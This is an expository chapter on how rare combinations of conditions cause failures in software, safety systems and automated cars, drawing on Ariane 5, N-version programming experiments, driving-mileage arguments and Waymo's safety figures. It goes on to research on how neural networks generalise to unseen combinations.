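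The same difficulty affects combinations of factors. *Human factors at sea*, a study of ship accidents, reports that collisions commonly resulted from inadequate planning together with a problem in identifying the other vessel or its speed. To know how much this pairing raises the risk, a researcher would need to know how often crews have both problems without colliding. If Cook is right that complex systems normally run with many faults, this could happen quite often. If investigators examined an ordinary flight or voyage as closely as a fatal one, they might find several factors there as well.

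Belcastro and Foster made one comparison, between fatal and non-fatal accidents, and found no significant difference. Because both groups consist of accidents, this cannot show which combinations turn a normal flight into an accident. Their data are still useful for identifying recurrent sequences that designers could interrupt, but they are weak evidence that combinations cause most accidents.

### The interaction rule in software

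Factors are easier to count in software failures because a tester can often rerun a program with one condition changed and see whether it still fails. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure. Suppose a microwave oven's controller fails when the power is set to "High" and the time to 20 minutes, but not when only one of these is true. This failure needs two conditions, so a tester who tries every pair of settings will find it.

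The paper's authors analysed error reports from a large NASA system for collecting and storing scientific data, and compared them with earlier studies of other software:

| Software | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 of 342 US recalls, from 15 years of data | 97% of flaws needed one or two conditions; the most complex needed four |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | Bug reports on early releases | Over 70% of failures needed one or two conditions; none needed more than six |
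| NASA data system | 329 error reports from development and integration testing | No failure needed more than six conditions |
| Remote Agent, planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft | Bugs of several kinds | Tests of every pair of input values found over 80% of correctness and convergence flaws, but only about half of engine and interface bugs |
| Operating system functions in 15 commercial systems | Errors detected in testing | Tests of every single value triggered over 80% of them |

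A single condition was often enough to cause a failure. According to Kuhn, 65 per cent of medical-device faults had a single trigger. Some major failures did too. On the warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field made the software divide by zero, which crashed the local network and disabled the ship.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page for software testers, uses the name *interaction rule* for the finding that one or two factors cause most software failures and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. By 2023 Kuhn had collected ten datasets, including some from database and network security software, and none contained a failure that needed more than six factors. The datasets varied widely in how many failures had a single trigger, but they varied less as the number of factors rose. Testing every possible combination of conditions is nearly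 always impossible, but if the rule holds, testers only have to include all the small combinations. Covering arrays let them do so with far fewer tests.

However, the evidence for the rule is incomplete. The figure of 97 per cent for medical devices leaves out 233 of the 342 recalls because their records contained too little information to count the conditions. Only 106 recalls, or 31 per cent, are known to have needed one or two conditions. The excluded recalls may have been similar, but if some records were vague because nobody could work out what had triggered the failure, the excluded group would contain more failures that needed several conditions.

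The records also include only failures that somebody met and reported. A fault that needs eight conditions might stay hidden throughout a program's life. The lack of known failures with more than six factors is therefore weaker evidence of a limit than it seems, especially for a system that will run for billions of hours. Kuhn found that failures in widely used or heavily tested software tend to need more conditions, presumably because users and testers find the simple ones first. However, some of the highest counts may be too high, because the researchers assumed that a condition mattered whenever a browser or server report was unclear about it.

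Surprisingly, the 2004 results did not clearly show that failures in products already in use were harder to trigger than failures in software still under development. The medical-device failures were among the simplest. This fits Kuhn's later explanation if the explanation depends on how much a program has been used and tested, rather than whether it is on sale. A specialised medical device may reach patients after far less use than an early version of a popular web server has had.

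Kuhn and colleagues add that testing all small combinations is close to exhaustive only under two conditions. The software must not depend on complex sequences of events, and each variable must have few possible values, or values that a tester can divide into a few groups that the program treats alike. They cite NASA's Mars Pathfinder, on which a complicated series of events led to a priority inversion, in which an urgent task has to wait for a less urgent one, and critical processes locked up. The condition about sequences matters for automated cars and robots, which constantly depend on sequences of events.

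### One trigger and many decisions at Ariane 5

The accident and software counts conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Kuhn and colleagues counted the conditions that made each program fail, but not the programming error itself, the reasons testers had missed it, or the safeguards that might have stopped it from doing harm. Accident investigators include all of these. They also study harm to people or property, which usually requires several safeguards to fail in a well-protected system, whereas a software failure can be just a wrong result.

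The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 illustrates the difference because people have counted the causes of its failure in both ways. The rocket took off from Kourou, French Guiana, on 4 June 1996 and broke up within 40 seconds. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement, one active and the other a backup with identical hardware and software.

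Each unit failed to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer because the number exceeded the format's maximum of 32,767. The error made the unit shut down. The backup failed first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, the rocket veered sharply, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

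Kuhn and colleagues count one triggering condition for the Ariane 5 failure, a horizontal velocity higher than on earlier rockets. Ariane 4 had flown safely with the same type of inertial reference unit because its trajectory could not produce such a large value while the relevant code was running. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast by design, so the failure required no coincidence.

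The inquiry board found many more contributing factors. The code aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but they kept it so that the two rockets would share software. They had also identified seven variables that could cause this type of error, but protected only four to stay within a limit they had set on the computer's workload. They left the velocity variable unprotected because they wrongly believed that it was physically limited or had a large safety margin.

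The specification also required the unit to shut down after any such error. This made sense for a random hardware fault, which would leave the backup working, but both units ran identical software, so the same error disabled both. The project's partners had agreed to omit Ariane 5's trajectory from the unit's specification. In 1992 they decided to simulate complete flights with a software model of the unit instead of the unit itself. Reviewers did not realise that the remaining tests were inadequate.

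A tester could have found the fault without knowing about any of these decisions. According to the inquiry board, a ground test with simulated signals from Ariane 5's expected flight would have exposed it. The longer list helps explain why nobody ran that test and find ways to prevent similar losses. For example, the board recommended switching off the alignment code at lift-off and not allowing sensors to stop sending their best available data. Even the count of one factor depends on treating the design as fixed, because the same velocity would have been harmless if the code had stopped at lift-off.

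### Whether the rule holds for autonomous systems

The Ariane 5 accident had many contributing factors and a simple trigger, but one case can't show that this is usual. The evidence for the interaction rule comes mainly from conventional software, and in his 2023 slides Kuhn listed as an open research question whether the small numbers of factors are "also true of autonomous systems".

Kuhn's explanation of the rule is based on branches, the points where a conventional program checks one or more conditions and chooses what to do next. His model starts from the number of conditions at these branches and simulates repeated testing, and its results came close to the recorded figures. If the rule arises from how programmers write branches, it may not apply to a neural network, whose responses depend on learned weights. A network might still fail mostly on one or two conditions, but the software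 records give no direct evidence of this.

Of the systems in the 2004 paper, Remote Agent is the most relevant to autonomous systems, since it planned a spacecraft's operations without human intervention. Tests of every pair of inputs missed about half of its engine and interface bugs, and the researchers did not investigate how many conditions it took to trigger the missed bugs. Remote Agent was an expert system, which works from explicit rules and knowledge supplied by people, so these results are only weak evidence about neural networks.

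## How often combinations occur and how much driving it takes to meet one

If the interaction rule holds for automated cars, most of their failures require only a few conditions to occur together. A tester still has to encounter that combination, which can take a very long time on the road. How long depends on how often each condition occurs and whether the conditions tend to coincide.

### Multiplying small chances

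Two conditions are *independent* if the presence of one does not change the chance of the other. The chance that independent conditions coincide is the product of their separate chances. If a low sun, a flatbed trailer, a faded lane marking and a pedestrian in the road are independent, and each is present in one mile in 100, then all four are present in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of all miles, or one mile in 100 million.

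A car may drive 100 million miles without meeting a combination of factors that occurs, on average, once every 100 million miles. If p is the chance of meeting the combination in any one mile, the chance of missing it for n miles in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of meeting it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 100 million, that chance is about 63 per cent after 100 million miles. For small values of p, it reaches 95 per cent when n is about 3/p, which here is about 300 million miles.

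Suppose that two of the four conditions always occur together, as heavy rain and a wet road do. Only three things then have to coincide, so the combination occurs in one mile in a million. About 3 million miles give the same 95 per cent chance of meeting it, which is a hundredth of the driving needed when all four conditions are independent. Dependence can also make a combination less likely. Deep snow and a hot road surface may each be common over a year, but a vehicle will never meet both at once.

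The formula also assumes that each mile's conditions are independent of the last mile's, but real conditions persist. If the combination still filled one mile in 100 million but lasted ten miles each time, episodes would be a billion miles apart on average, and the tester would need to drive about 3 billion miles. A car may also meet the combination without failing. If it mishandles the combination only one time in ten, it needs ten times the driving before the fault is likely to show.

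### Safeguards with a shared weakness

Engineers use the same multiplication to estimate how much protection several safeguards give. Suppose two sensors can each detect an obstacle, and each fails once in 10,000 uses. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million uses. Much of the confidence people place in layered safeguards, the slices in the Swiss cheese model, comes from this calculation.

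The *beta-factor model* corrects this calculation for common causes. It divides each sensor's failures into those that affect it alone and a fraction, beta, that affect both sensors at once. If each sensor fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is about beta × p for the shared failures, plus ((1 − beta) × p)² for separate failures that coincide. With p at one in 10,000 and beta at one tenth, the first term is one in 100,000 and the second is less than one in 100 million. The pair therefore fails about a thousand times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

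Almost all of that risk comes from the shared causes, so a third sensor with the same weakness would hardly reduce it. For example, fog that blinds two cameras will usually blind a third. Beta was in effect 1 for the numerical error that destroyed Ariane 5, because both measuring units ran the same software.

Even a tiny beta matters when the target is very low. If only one failure in 10,000 had a shared cause, these sensors would still fail together twice as often as independent ones. An engineer would have to see tens of thousands of failures to establish that beta was that small. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software, no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical systems require.

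### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers had hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, their versions would fail independently. In *N-version programming*, a system runs several such versions and accepts the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the universities of Virginia and California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random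 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and checked the results against another program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

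Some pairs were much worse than the average. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from Irvine failed on every one of those 323 tests. Independence would predict less than one joint failure for this pair. (Two programs can fail on the same test with different wrong answers, in which case a system that compares them will at least notice the disagreement.)

The programmers had not copied each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and the programmers had named very similar parts as the most difficult. A difficult input can therefore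 make programs fail together even if they share no code. An unusual combination of conditions may be the kind of input that every designer overlooks.

The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, but the one with the most real-time software experience also made several of the shared mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. The original paper concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and that designers of critical systems should wait for more evidence before relying on it.

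### Errors that AI models may share

N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical work because of its high cost, but language models now write programs cheaply. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026), people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. Here too, it is doubtful that the versions fail independently, because versions from one model come from the same weights and training data, and different models may have learned from much of the same public code.

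The same problem arises when one model checks another's work. Suppose the first model makes a mistake on one task in 20 and the checker misses one mistake in 20. If the two are independent, a mistake gets through on one task in 400. If the tasks the first model gets wrong are also hard for the checker, so that it misses half of those mistakes, a mistake gets through on one task in 40. These rates are invented, and the students' results cannot supply real ones for language models, but the same method applies. A developer can run two models on the same tasks and compare the rate at which both fail with the product of their separate failure rates.

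### When dependence adds little risk

Shared weaknesses matter most if an accident requires every safeguard to fail, and can matter very little if one frequent failure is enough. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a mathematical model of an automated car. In the model, an accident begins with a hazard that requires the car to brake. The perception system may miss the hazard for a moment. The *driving policy*, which decides how the car moves, may also respond wrongly, whether or not the system detected the hazard in time.

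Popov and colleagues used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often hazards arise. They could not measure some of the failure rates, so they tried a range of values and checked how each affected the accident risk. In some runs, they assumed that the driving policy failed 100 or 1,000 times as often after a late detection as after a prompt one. Even this very strong dependence made almost no difference to the risk.

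This is because the car seldom overlooked anything. If perception misses one hazard in 10,000 and the driving policy is then 100 times as likely to fail, those misses raise the overall risk of failure by roughly 100/10,000, or 1 per cent. In nearly all the accidents, the driving policy mishandled a hazard that the car had seen. On those figures, a developer would gain much more by improving the policy's ordinary behaviour than by protecting it against rare double failures.

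The result depends on perception being that good, and Popov and colleagues thought even one miss in 1,000 was probably very optimistic. If perception missed one hazard in 100, the same hundredfold dependence would roughly double the risk. So a tester should ask how often the first part of a combination occurs, and how often the system fails without it, before worrying about the combination.

### The 275 million miles

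Developers could avoid many of these calculations by driving their cars for long enough and counting the crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far they would have to drive in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. The calculation is the same as for meeting a combination, except that the event is a death. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the RAND study. If an automated car were exactly that dangerous, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − p)^n, where p, the chance of a death in any one mile, is 0.0000000109. That chance falls to 5 per cent at about 275 million miles. Driving that far without a death would therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the car's death rate is no higher than the human one.

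A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years, even if nobody died during the test. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

A car that is only slightly safer than human drivers is much harder to assess. If its death rate were 20 per cent lower, it would have about 43 deaths over the roughly 5 billion miles in which human drivers would have 54, and random variation alone could often produce a gap nearly that large. Kalra and Paddock found that some demonstrations would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety.

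Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, made the same kind of calculation for New York's taxis, which had seven crashes causing death or serious injury in about 941 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive 401 million miles without such a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate of such crashes was no higher. Koopman and Wagner called this figure optimistic because it assumes that the test miles are typical of later driving and that failures occur independently.

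### A long tail of surprises

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gives another reason to doubt that driving can find every problem. He argues that the surprises an automated car may meet form a long tail, in which each is very rare but there are so many that together they pose a serious risk. Fixing the ones found in testing may therefore do little to reduce that risk.

Two imaginary cars each fail once in 100,000 miles because they meet a situation they cannot handle. The first car has ten such situations, and each arises once in a million miles. The second has 1,000, and each arises once in 100 million miles. Engineers drive both cars for 10 million miles and fix every problem the first time they see it. They will almost certainly find all ten of the first car's problems, but they will find only about 95 of the second car's. The second car will still meet an unsolved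 problem about every 110,000 miles. Both cars had the same failure rate before the test, so the engineers could not have used that rate to tell which car they had.

Combinations easily produce a tail of this kind. Suppose there are 50 independent conditions, each present in one mile in 100. They form 230,300 different sets of four, and any particular set occurs once in 100 million miles. But a car will meet at least four of the conditions together about once every 600 miles, and the combination will rarely be one it has met before.

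Most of these combinations will be harmless. A car that reliably brakes for any large object across its path needs no separate experience of white trailers, dark trailers and every kind of sky. The length of the tail depends on how many situations the car treats differently, not on how many an observer could describe. Koopman and Wagner suspected that learned systems treat too many differently. They pointed out that engineers do not write requirements for a learned component, so its training data take their place. If a moderately rare case is missing from the data, the component may respond to it unexpectedly, even if people consider the case almost identical to a familiar one.

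They recommended feeding a system invalid or corrupted inputs, which in their experience often revealed defects that extensive field testing had missed. Engineers can also make rare conditions more frequent in simulation and then adjust the results for the added frequency, a technique called importance sampling. Either approach gives more information per mile than waiting for rare conditions to occur in ordinary driving, but the tester has to know which conditions to introduce.

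### What Waymo's mileage establishes

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, a distance that seemed out of reach in 2016. That total comes from the safety figures Waymo publishes for Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82 per cent fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas.

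The percentages correspond to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. This gap is far too large to be due to chance. Even allowing for the small number of crashes, Waymo's true rate is unlikely to be more than about 15 per cent of the human rate, if the human figure is right.

Independent evidence supports this but is less striking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US motor insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. IIHS counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and had to judge this from the companies' descriptions. The crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher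 in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and Waymo's newer figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there, over 21 million miles.

Critics have questioned whether the comparison is fair, partly because Waymo's cars often drive empty, so a crash may injure fewer people, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in its report on the IIHS study. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflates have fallen by the same 82 per cent, and its own airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Another objection is that the human figures include old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo cites a study it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers of recent models. The study is weaker evidence than an independent one because Waymo took part in it, but anyone making the objection would still have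 to explain a very large difference.

It is therefore reasonable to conclude that Waymo's cars have been much safer on average than human drivers on the streets where they have operated. Their total mileage is close to 275 million miles, but it does not complete the test that Kalra and Paddock described. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a meaningful comparison.

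### What an average can conceal

An average gives little information about any particular rare combination. The table shows how likely Waymo's fleet is to have met combinations of different rarity, and how often each would occur in a year of American driving, which is roughly 3 trillion miles according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The table assumes that miles are independent and that each combination is equally common everywhere.

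| The combination occurs once in | Driving needed for a 95% chance of meeting it | Chance of meeting it in 271.3 million miles | Occurrences a year in all US driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 30 million miles | Almost 100% | 300,000 |
| 100 million miles | 300 million miles | 93% | 30,000 |
| 1 billion miles | 3 billion miles | 24% | 3,000 |
| 10 billion miles | 30 billion miles | 3% | 300 |

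If a new fault in Waymo's software caused a serious crash whenever a particular combination of factors arose, and that combination arose once every 100 million miles, the company's rate of serious crashes would roughly double but still be about 90 per cent below the human rate. The fault would therefore matter little to someone deciding whether these cars save lives, but the good average would not help an engineer find it. Koopman has similarly complained, according to Infobae, that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

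Waymo argues that its cars now drive so far that they regularly meet difficult situations, such as another vehicle running a red light, and that its crash rate could not be so low if they handled these badly. This is a strong argument about hazards that recur every few thousand or even every million miles, but it doesn't show how the cars would handle a combination that the fleet has probably never met.

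The evidence is weaker still for new places. The published comparison covers only surface streets, while freeways account for 22 per cent of police-recorded crashes involving human drivers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. None of the five areas gets much snow. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the company plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto, where snow is common, in 2028. A move can introduce new conditions and also change how often old ones occur. If two of the four conditions in the first example became ten times as common, the combination would occur once in a million miles instead of once in 100 million, and a fault that had never mattered could become a regular problem.

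Early results from a single new city also can't show much about whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. Waymo reports no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over that distance, so a fleet with the human crash rate would have about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

The 271.3 million miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo combines them because dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes to compare, and it notes that researchers do the same for other safety technologies. The total therefore measures the programme's overall record rather than the safety of the current version, since an update can introduce a fault that was not present during earlier driving.

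The fleet is at least large enough for a big change in safety to show up quickly. It added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes over that distance, so if a version had become as dangerous as they are, it would probably be noticeable within three months. A change in the death rate would take longer to detect, because at that mileage even the national human rate would produce only about one death every two quarters.

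Waymo assesses each release against its own criteria before use, with evidence from several kinds of test rather than mileage alone. Developers commonly start with a small fleet and enlarge it if nothing alarming happens, a practice that Popov and colleagues discuss. This limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt at first. But a combination that arises once in a billion miles will probably not appear until the fleet is large, when every car in it may be running the same software.

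## How learned components respond to unfamiliar combinations

A car can handle a combination of conditions that it has never encountered. Its neural networks may respond correctly to rain at night after learning about night and rain separately, but good results in each condition alone do not guarantee this. Researchers have tested image classifiers and simulated robots on unfamiliar combinations and found both successes and failures.

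### Every value present, one pair missing

Suppose that engineers train a network to detect pedestrians with 100,000 images from a city where the test drivers went home whenever it rained after dark:

| | Clear | Rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 70,000 | 15,000 | 85,000 |
| Night | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Total | 85,000 | 15,000 | 100,000 |

Suppose a network is trained on many images taken at night and many taken in rain, but none taken in rain at night. Separate totals for night and rain would not reveal this gap. If the engineers hold back some of these images for testing, the network may do well on them because none shows the missing combination.

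Let p(a, b) be the share of the data with light a and weather b. The *marginal* share of a value is its total across the other factor, so p(night) and p(rain) are both 0.15. A pair is an unseen combination if p(a) and p(b) are above zero but p(a, b) is zero. The *support* is the set of cases whose share is above zero. Day, night, clear weather and rain all occur, so the marginal supports are complete, but the joint support has only three of the four pairs because night rain is missing. If light and weather had been independent in these images, night rain would have made up 0.15 × 0.15 of them, or about 2,250 images.

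Much larger datasets have such gaps too. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, checked which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a huge collection of images with text, and found most pairs missing. Even "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent. (The images may have fewer gaps than the words, since the caption for a tiny seat may just say "seat".)

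The ability to cope with these gaps is called *compositional generalisation*. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a theoretical paper on language models, defines it as giving the right distribution of outputs both on the combinations that can occur in training (the training support) and on a strictly larger set. The larger set can leave out impossible combinations, such as deep snow on a hot road.

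### When known parts are enough

A network trained only on dry nights and rainy days may struggle with night rain because the scene contains something new, such as headlights reflected off a wet road. It may also struggle because the rules it has learned conflict. For example, it might have learned to look for bright shapes when the image is dark and to ignore bright smears when it is raining. Both rules could work throughout the training data, but in night rain the network may ignore a pedestrian lit by the headlights.

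Training alone cannot ensure that a network handles unfamiliar combinations correctly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, cannot provably distinguish a compositional solution, which works on new combinations of familiar parts, from another that fits the same data. Something else, such as the network's design, has to favour the compositional solution. The paper adds that the chance of reaching a correct solution falls sharply as the number of unseen combinations grows.

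Uselis and colleagues proved that one kind of internal structure would be enough. A network converts an image into a list of numbers, its *representation*, before classifying it. Suppose that the representation is additive, so that each value contributes a fixed amount whatever the other values are. Writing u for the representation, night rain then follows from the three pairs in the table:

u(night, rain) = u(night, clear) + u(day, rain) − u(day, clear)

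For two factors with ten values each, two suitably chosen combinations per value would be enough, or 20 of the 100 possible combinations. The proof also assumes that each value contributes an independent direction to the representation, which is impossible if there are too many values.

*Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives a condition for generalising to new combinations that does not rely on addition. It treats an image as the output of modules, each of which depends on only some of the factors. A model can handle "peacock eating rice" only if it has learned the eating module from another example, such as a chicken eating rice. Generalisation is easier when each module depends on few factors, because a suitable example is more likely to exist. Headlight glare on a wet road depends on both darkness and water, so a model would not learn it from separate images of night and rain, but might learn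 it from images of a street that a cleaning lorry had just washed on a night without rain.

*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) summarises a theorem by Wiedemer and colleagues that gives a related condition. The training data must vary enough in the other factors while one stays fixed. The paper also found that image generators handle new combinations less well when training gives them only coarse or incomplete information about the factors. It calls the link with the theorem suggestive, because the theorem does not cover coarse or incomplete information.

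### Variety of combinations against quantity of images

These conditions are hard to check inside a real network, so Uselis and colleagues measured performance directly. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to identify two properties of each image, such as an object's colour and shape. In their basic experiment, each property had three values, giving nine possible combinations. They trained the network on six of these, so that each value appeared with two of its three possible partners, and tested it on the remaining three.

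The network was almost perfect on the combinations it had seen. On unseen combinations, its accuracy at recognising handwritten digits, for example, fell by around 78 per cent, but every dataset had at least one property for which accuracy fell by 17 per cent or less. These results probably overstate how well the network would perform in practice, because in each run the researchers kept the version that did best on the unseen combinations, which engineers cannot do in practice.

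Quadrupling the training set with more images of the same combinations hardly helped, and drops of 60 to 80 per cent remained. This is less surprising given that each value in that experiment appeared with only one partner. If every square is red and every red object is square, a network cannot learn which property is which from any number of red squares.

Training on more varied combinations did help. When training covered less than a tenth of the combinations, the network did no better than chance on the rest. With coverage between a quarter and three-quarters, its accuracy on unseen combinations was 60 to 80 per cent, and above three-quarters it passed 90 per cent on most datasets. At this highest level of coverage, its representations also became nearly additive, as the theory would suggest, but the experiment does not prove that this caused the improvement.

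Three-quarters of the combinations is a lot for engineers to cover when there are many factors. The experiments varied only two labelled factors at a time, so they do not establish what share of larger combinations a network would need. A single threshold is also unlikely to suit every pair of factors. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) found some pairs much harder than others, and some of the harder pairs were hard across several datasets.

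Networks already trained on large, general collections of images did better but were not reliable. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP and DINOv2, two older but widely used image models. The best model for each dataset scored above 90 per cent on some properties, with CLIP stronger on colour and DINOv2 on shape. No model reached the perfect score that the additive theory predicts, and all improved when further training included more combinations.

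### Testing for an interaction effect

A network can do badly under two conditions at once only because it does badly under each. To show that the combination itself matters, a tester has to compare the joint result with a prediction from the separate ones. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that is right on 90 per cent of images under one disturbance, 80 per cent under another and 70 per cent under a third. If the disturbances act independently, its accuracy under all three should be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.504. An interaction effect is the difference between the actual joint result and such a prediction.

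A difference between the measured and predicted accuracy could also be due to chance. With N test images and a predicted accuracy of 0.504, the standard error is √(0.504 × 0.496 / N), or about 0.016 for 1,000 images. A measured accuracy of 0.45 would then be 3.4 standard errors below the prediction, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. With only 100 images, it would be about 1.1 standard errors below, which could easily happen by chance. This calculation treats 0.504 as exact, though the three separate accuracies behind it are themselves estimates. To test many combinations together, Arif and colleagues divide each difference by its standard error, square the results and add them, which gives a chi-squared test.

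The plain product is valid only if the classifier is perfect when nothing disturbs it. One of the models that Arif and colleagues tested, which detects objects in images from a car, scored 82.2 per cent on ordinary images. If three disturbances had no effect, the model would still score 82.2 per cent under each of them, but the product would wrongly predict 55.5 per cent for all three together. A tester can correct for this by dividing each accuracy by the undisturbed accuracy, multiplying the results together, and then multiplying once by the undisturbed accuracy.

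Independence is also a stronger assumption than the absence of any true combination failure. Suppose that every image which fails under all three disturbances would also have failed under at least one of them alone. The joint accuracy then depends on how much the three groups of failures overlap:

| Which images fail | Accuracy under all three |
|---|---|
| The same images each time, as far as possible | 0.70 |
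| Overlapping only by chance | 0.504 |
| Different images each time | 0.40 |

An accuracy of 0.45 would be well below the figure expected under independence, but it could still occur if each disturbance caused failures on different images. Accuracy would have to fall below 0.40 to prove that some images fail only because of the combination. A tester who records the result for every image can look for these cases directly.

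### When one shift hides the others

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, ran the largest of these comparisons. They tested 26 algorithms, using more than 100,000 models, on 168 pairs of training and test sets drawn from eight datasets. In five of the eight, they created the differences between training and test data themselves.

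Jeon and colleagues' simplest dataset has squares, ellipses and hearts in several colours and sizes, and the model has to name the shape. In one kind of shift, a colour is rare in training, and in another it is absent. In a third, colour and shape have a *misleading correlation* in training, with nearly all the squares red, the ellipses yellow and the hearts blue. The test set contains every combination equally often. The researchers applied these shifts singly and together, using a different attribute for each.

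Several shifts at once usually reduced performance more than a single shift did. But adding a rare or absent value to a misleading correlation made almost no further difference, and the correlation alone reduced performance more than rare and absent values combined.

When the hardest of several shifts accounts for most of the lost accuracy, part of the reason may be that little accuracy remains for the others to reduce. For example, a network that judges shape entirely by colour will get a third of the test images right, because colour and shape match by chance in a third of them. That is no better than guessing among three shapes, so a strange background can hardly make it worse. This does not mean that the misleading correlation protects the model against other problems.

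Jeon and colleagues also based their comparison by number of shifts mainly on two datasets, the coloured shapes and a set of celebrity faces, where they could keep the training sets equal in size. The training sets for the five controlled datasets contained 49 to 1,600 images, far fewer than a car developer would use. Initial training on a large general dataset raised the average accuracy of one standard network from 62 to 82 per cent.

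### Predicting three disturbances from two

If interactions among three or more factors have small effects, testers can measure factors in pairs and predict the results of larger combinations. Arif and colleagues tried this on four image tasks and one language task. For each task they chose three disturbances, such as blur, brightness and zoom. Each disturbance was either absent or at one of five levels of severity, which gives 6³, or 216, combinations. They measured the 91 combinations that involved at most two disturbances, then trained a second model on the results to predict the other 125.

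The method's estimates of average accuracy for whole regions of the test space were off by less than 7 per cent overall, and it needed 60 to 80 per cent fewer classifier runs than testing everything. Its predictions for four disturbances at once, again based on results for single disturbances and pairs, had similar errors. This is some of the best evidence that small combinations carry most of the information about learned components, consistent with the interaction rule for conventional software.

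The predictions were least accurate where the disturbances were most severe. When all three were at level 3 or above, the error reached 0.109, so a predicted accuracy of 60 per cent could actually be 49 per cent. Errors were also larger and more variable on two of the five tasks, even though the second model had more data for them. Arif and colleagues accept that the predictions will be wrong if some effects on a classifier appear only when three or more disturbances are combined, and they suggest running a few three-way tests where this seems likely.

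As with Waymo's crash rate, an accurate average can hide a combination on which the classifier nearly always fails. An error of several percentage points is also far larger than the failure rates that matter on the road, where one fatal mistake in many millions of miles is significant. The method is useful for finding weak regions to test further, but far less useful for showing that a component is safe.

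Some of the failures may not be faults, because enough blur, noise and darkness will make an image unrecognisable to anyone. Arif and colleagues used automatic measures of image quality to identify such cases, but found that some images were recognisable while others with the same score were not, so a person still has to check the images.

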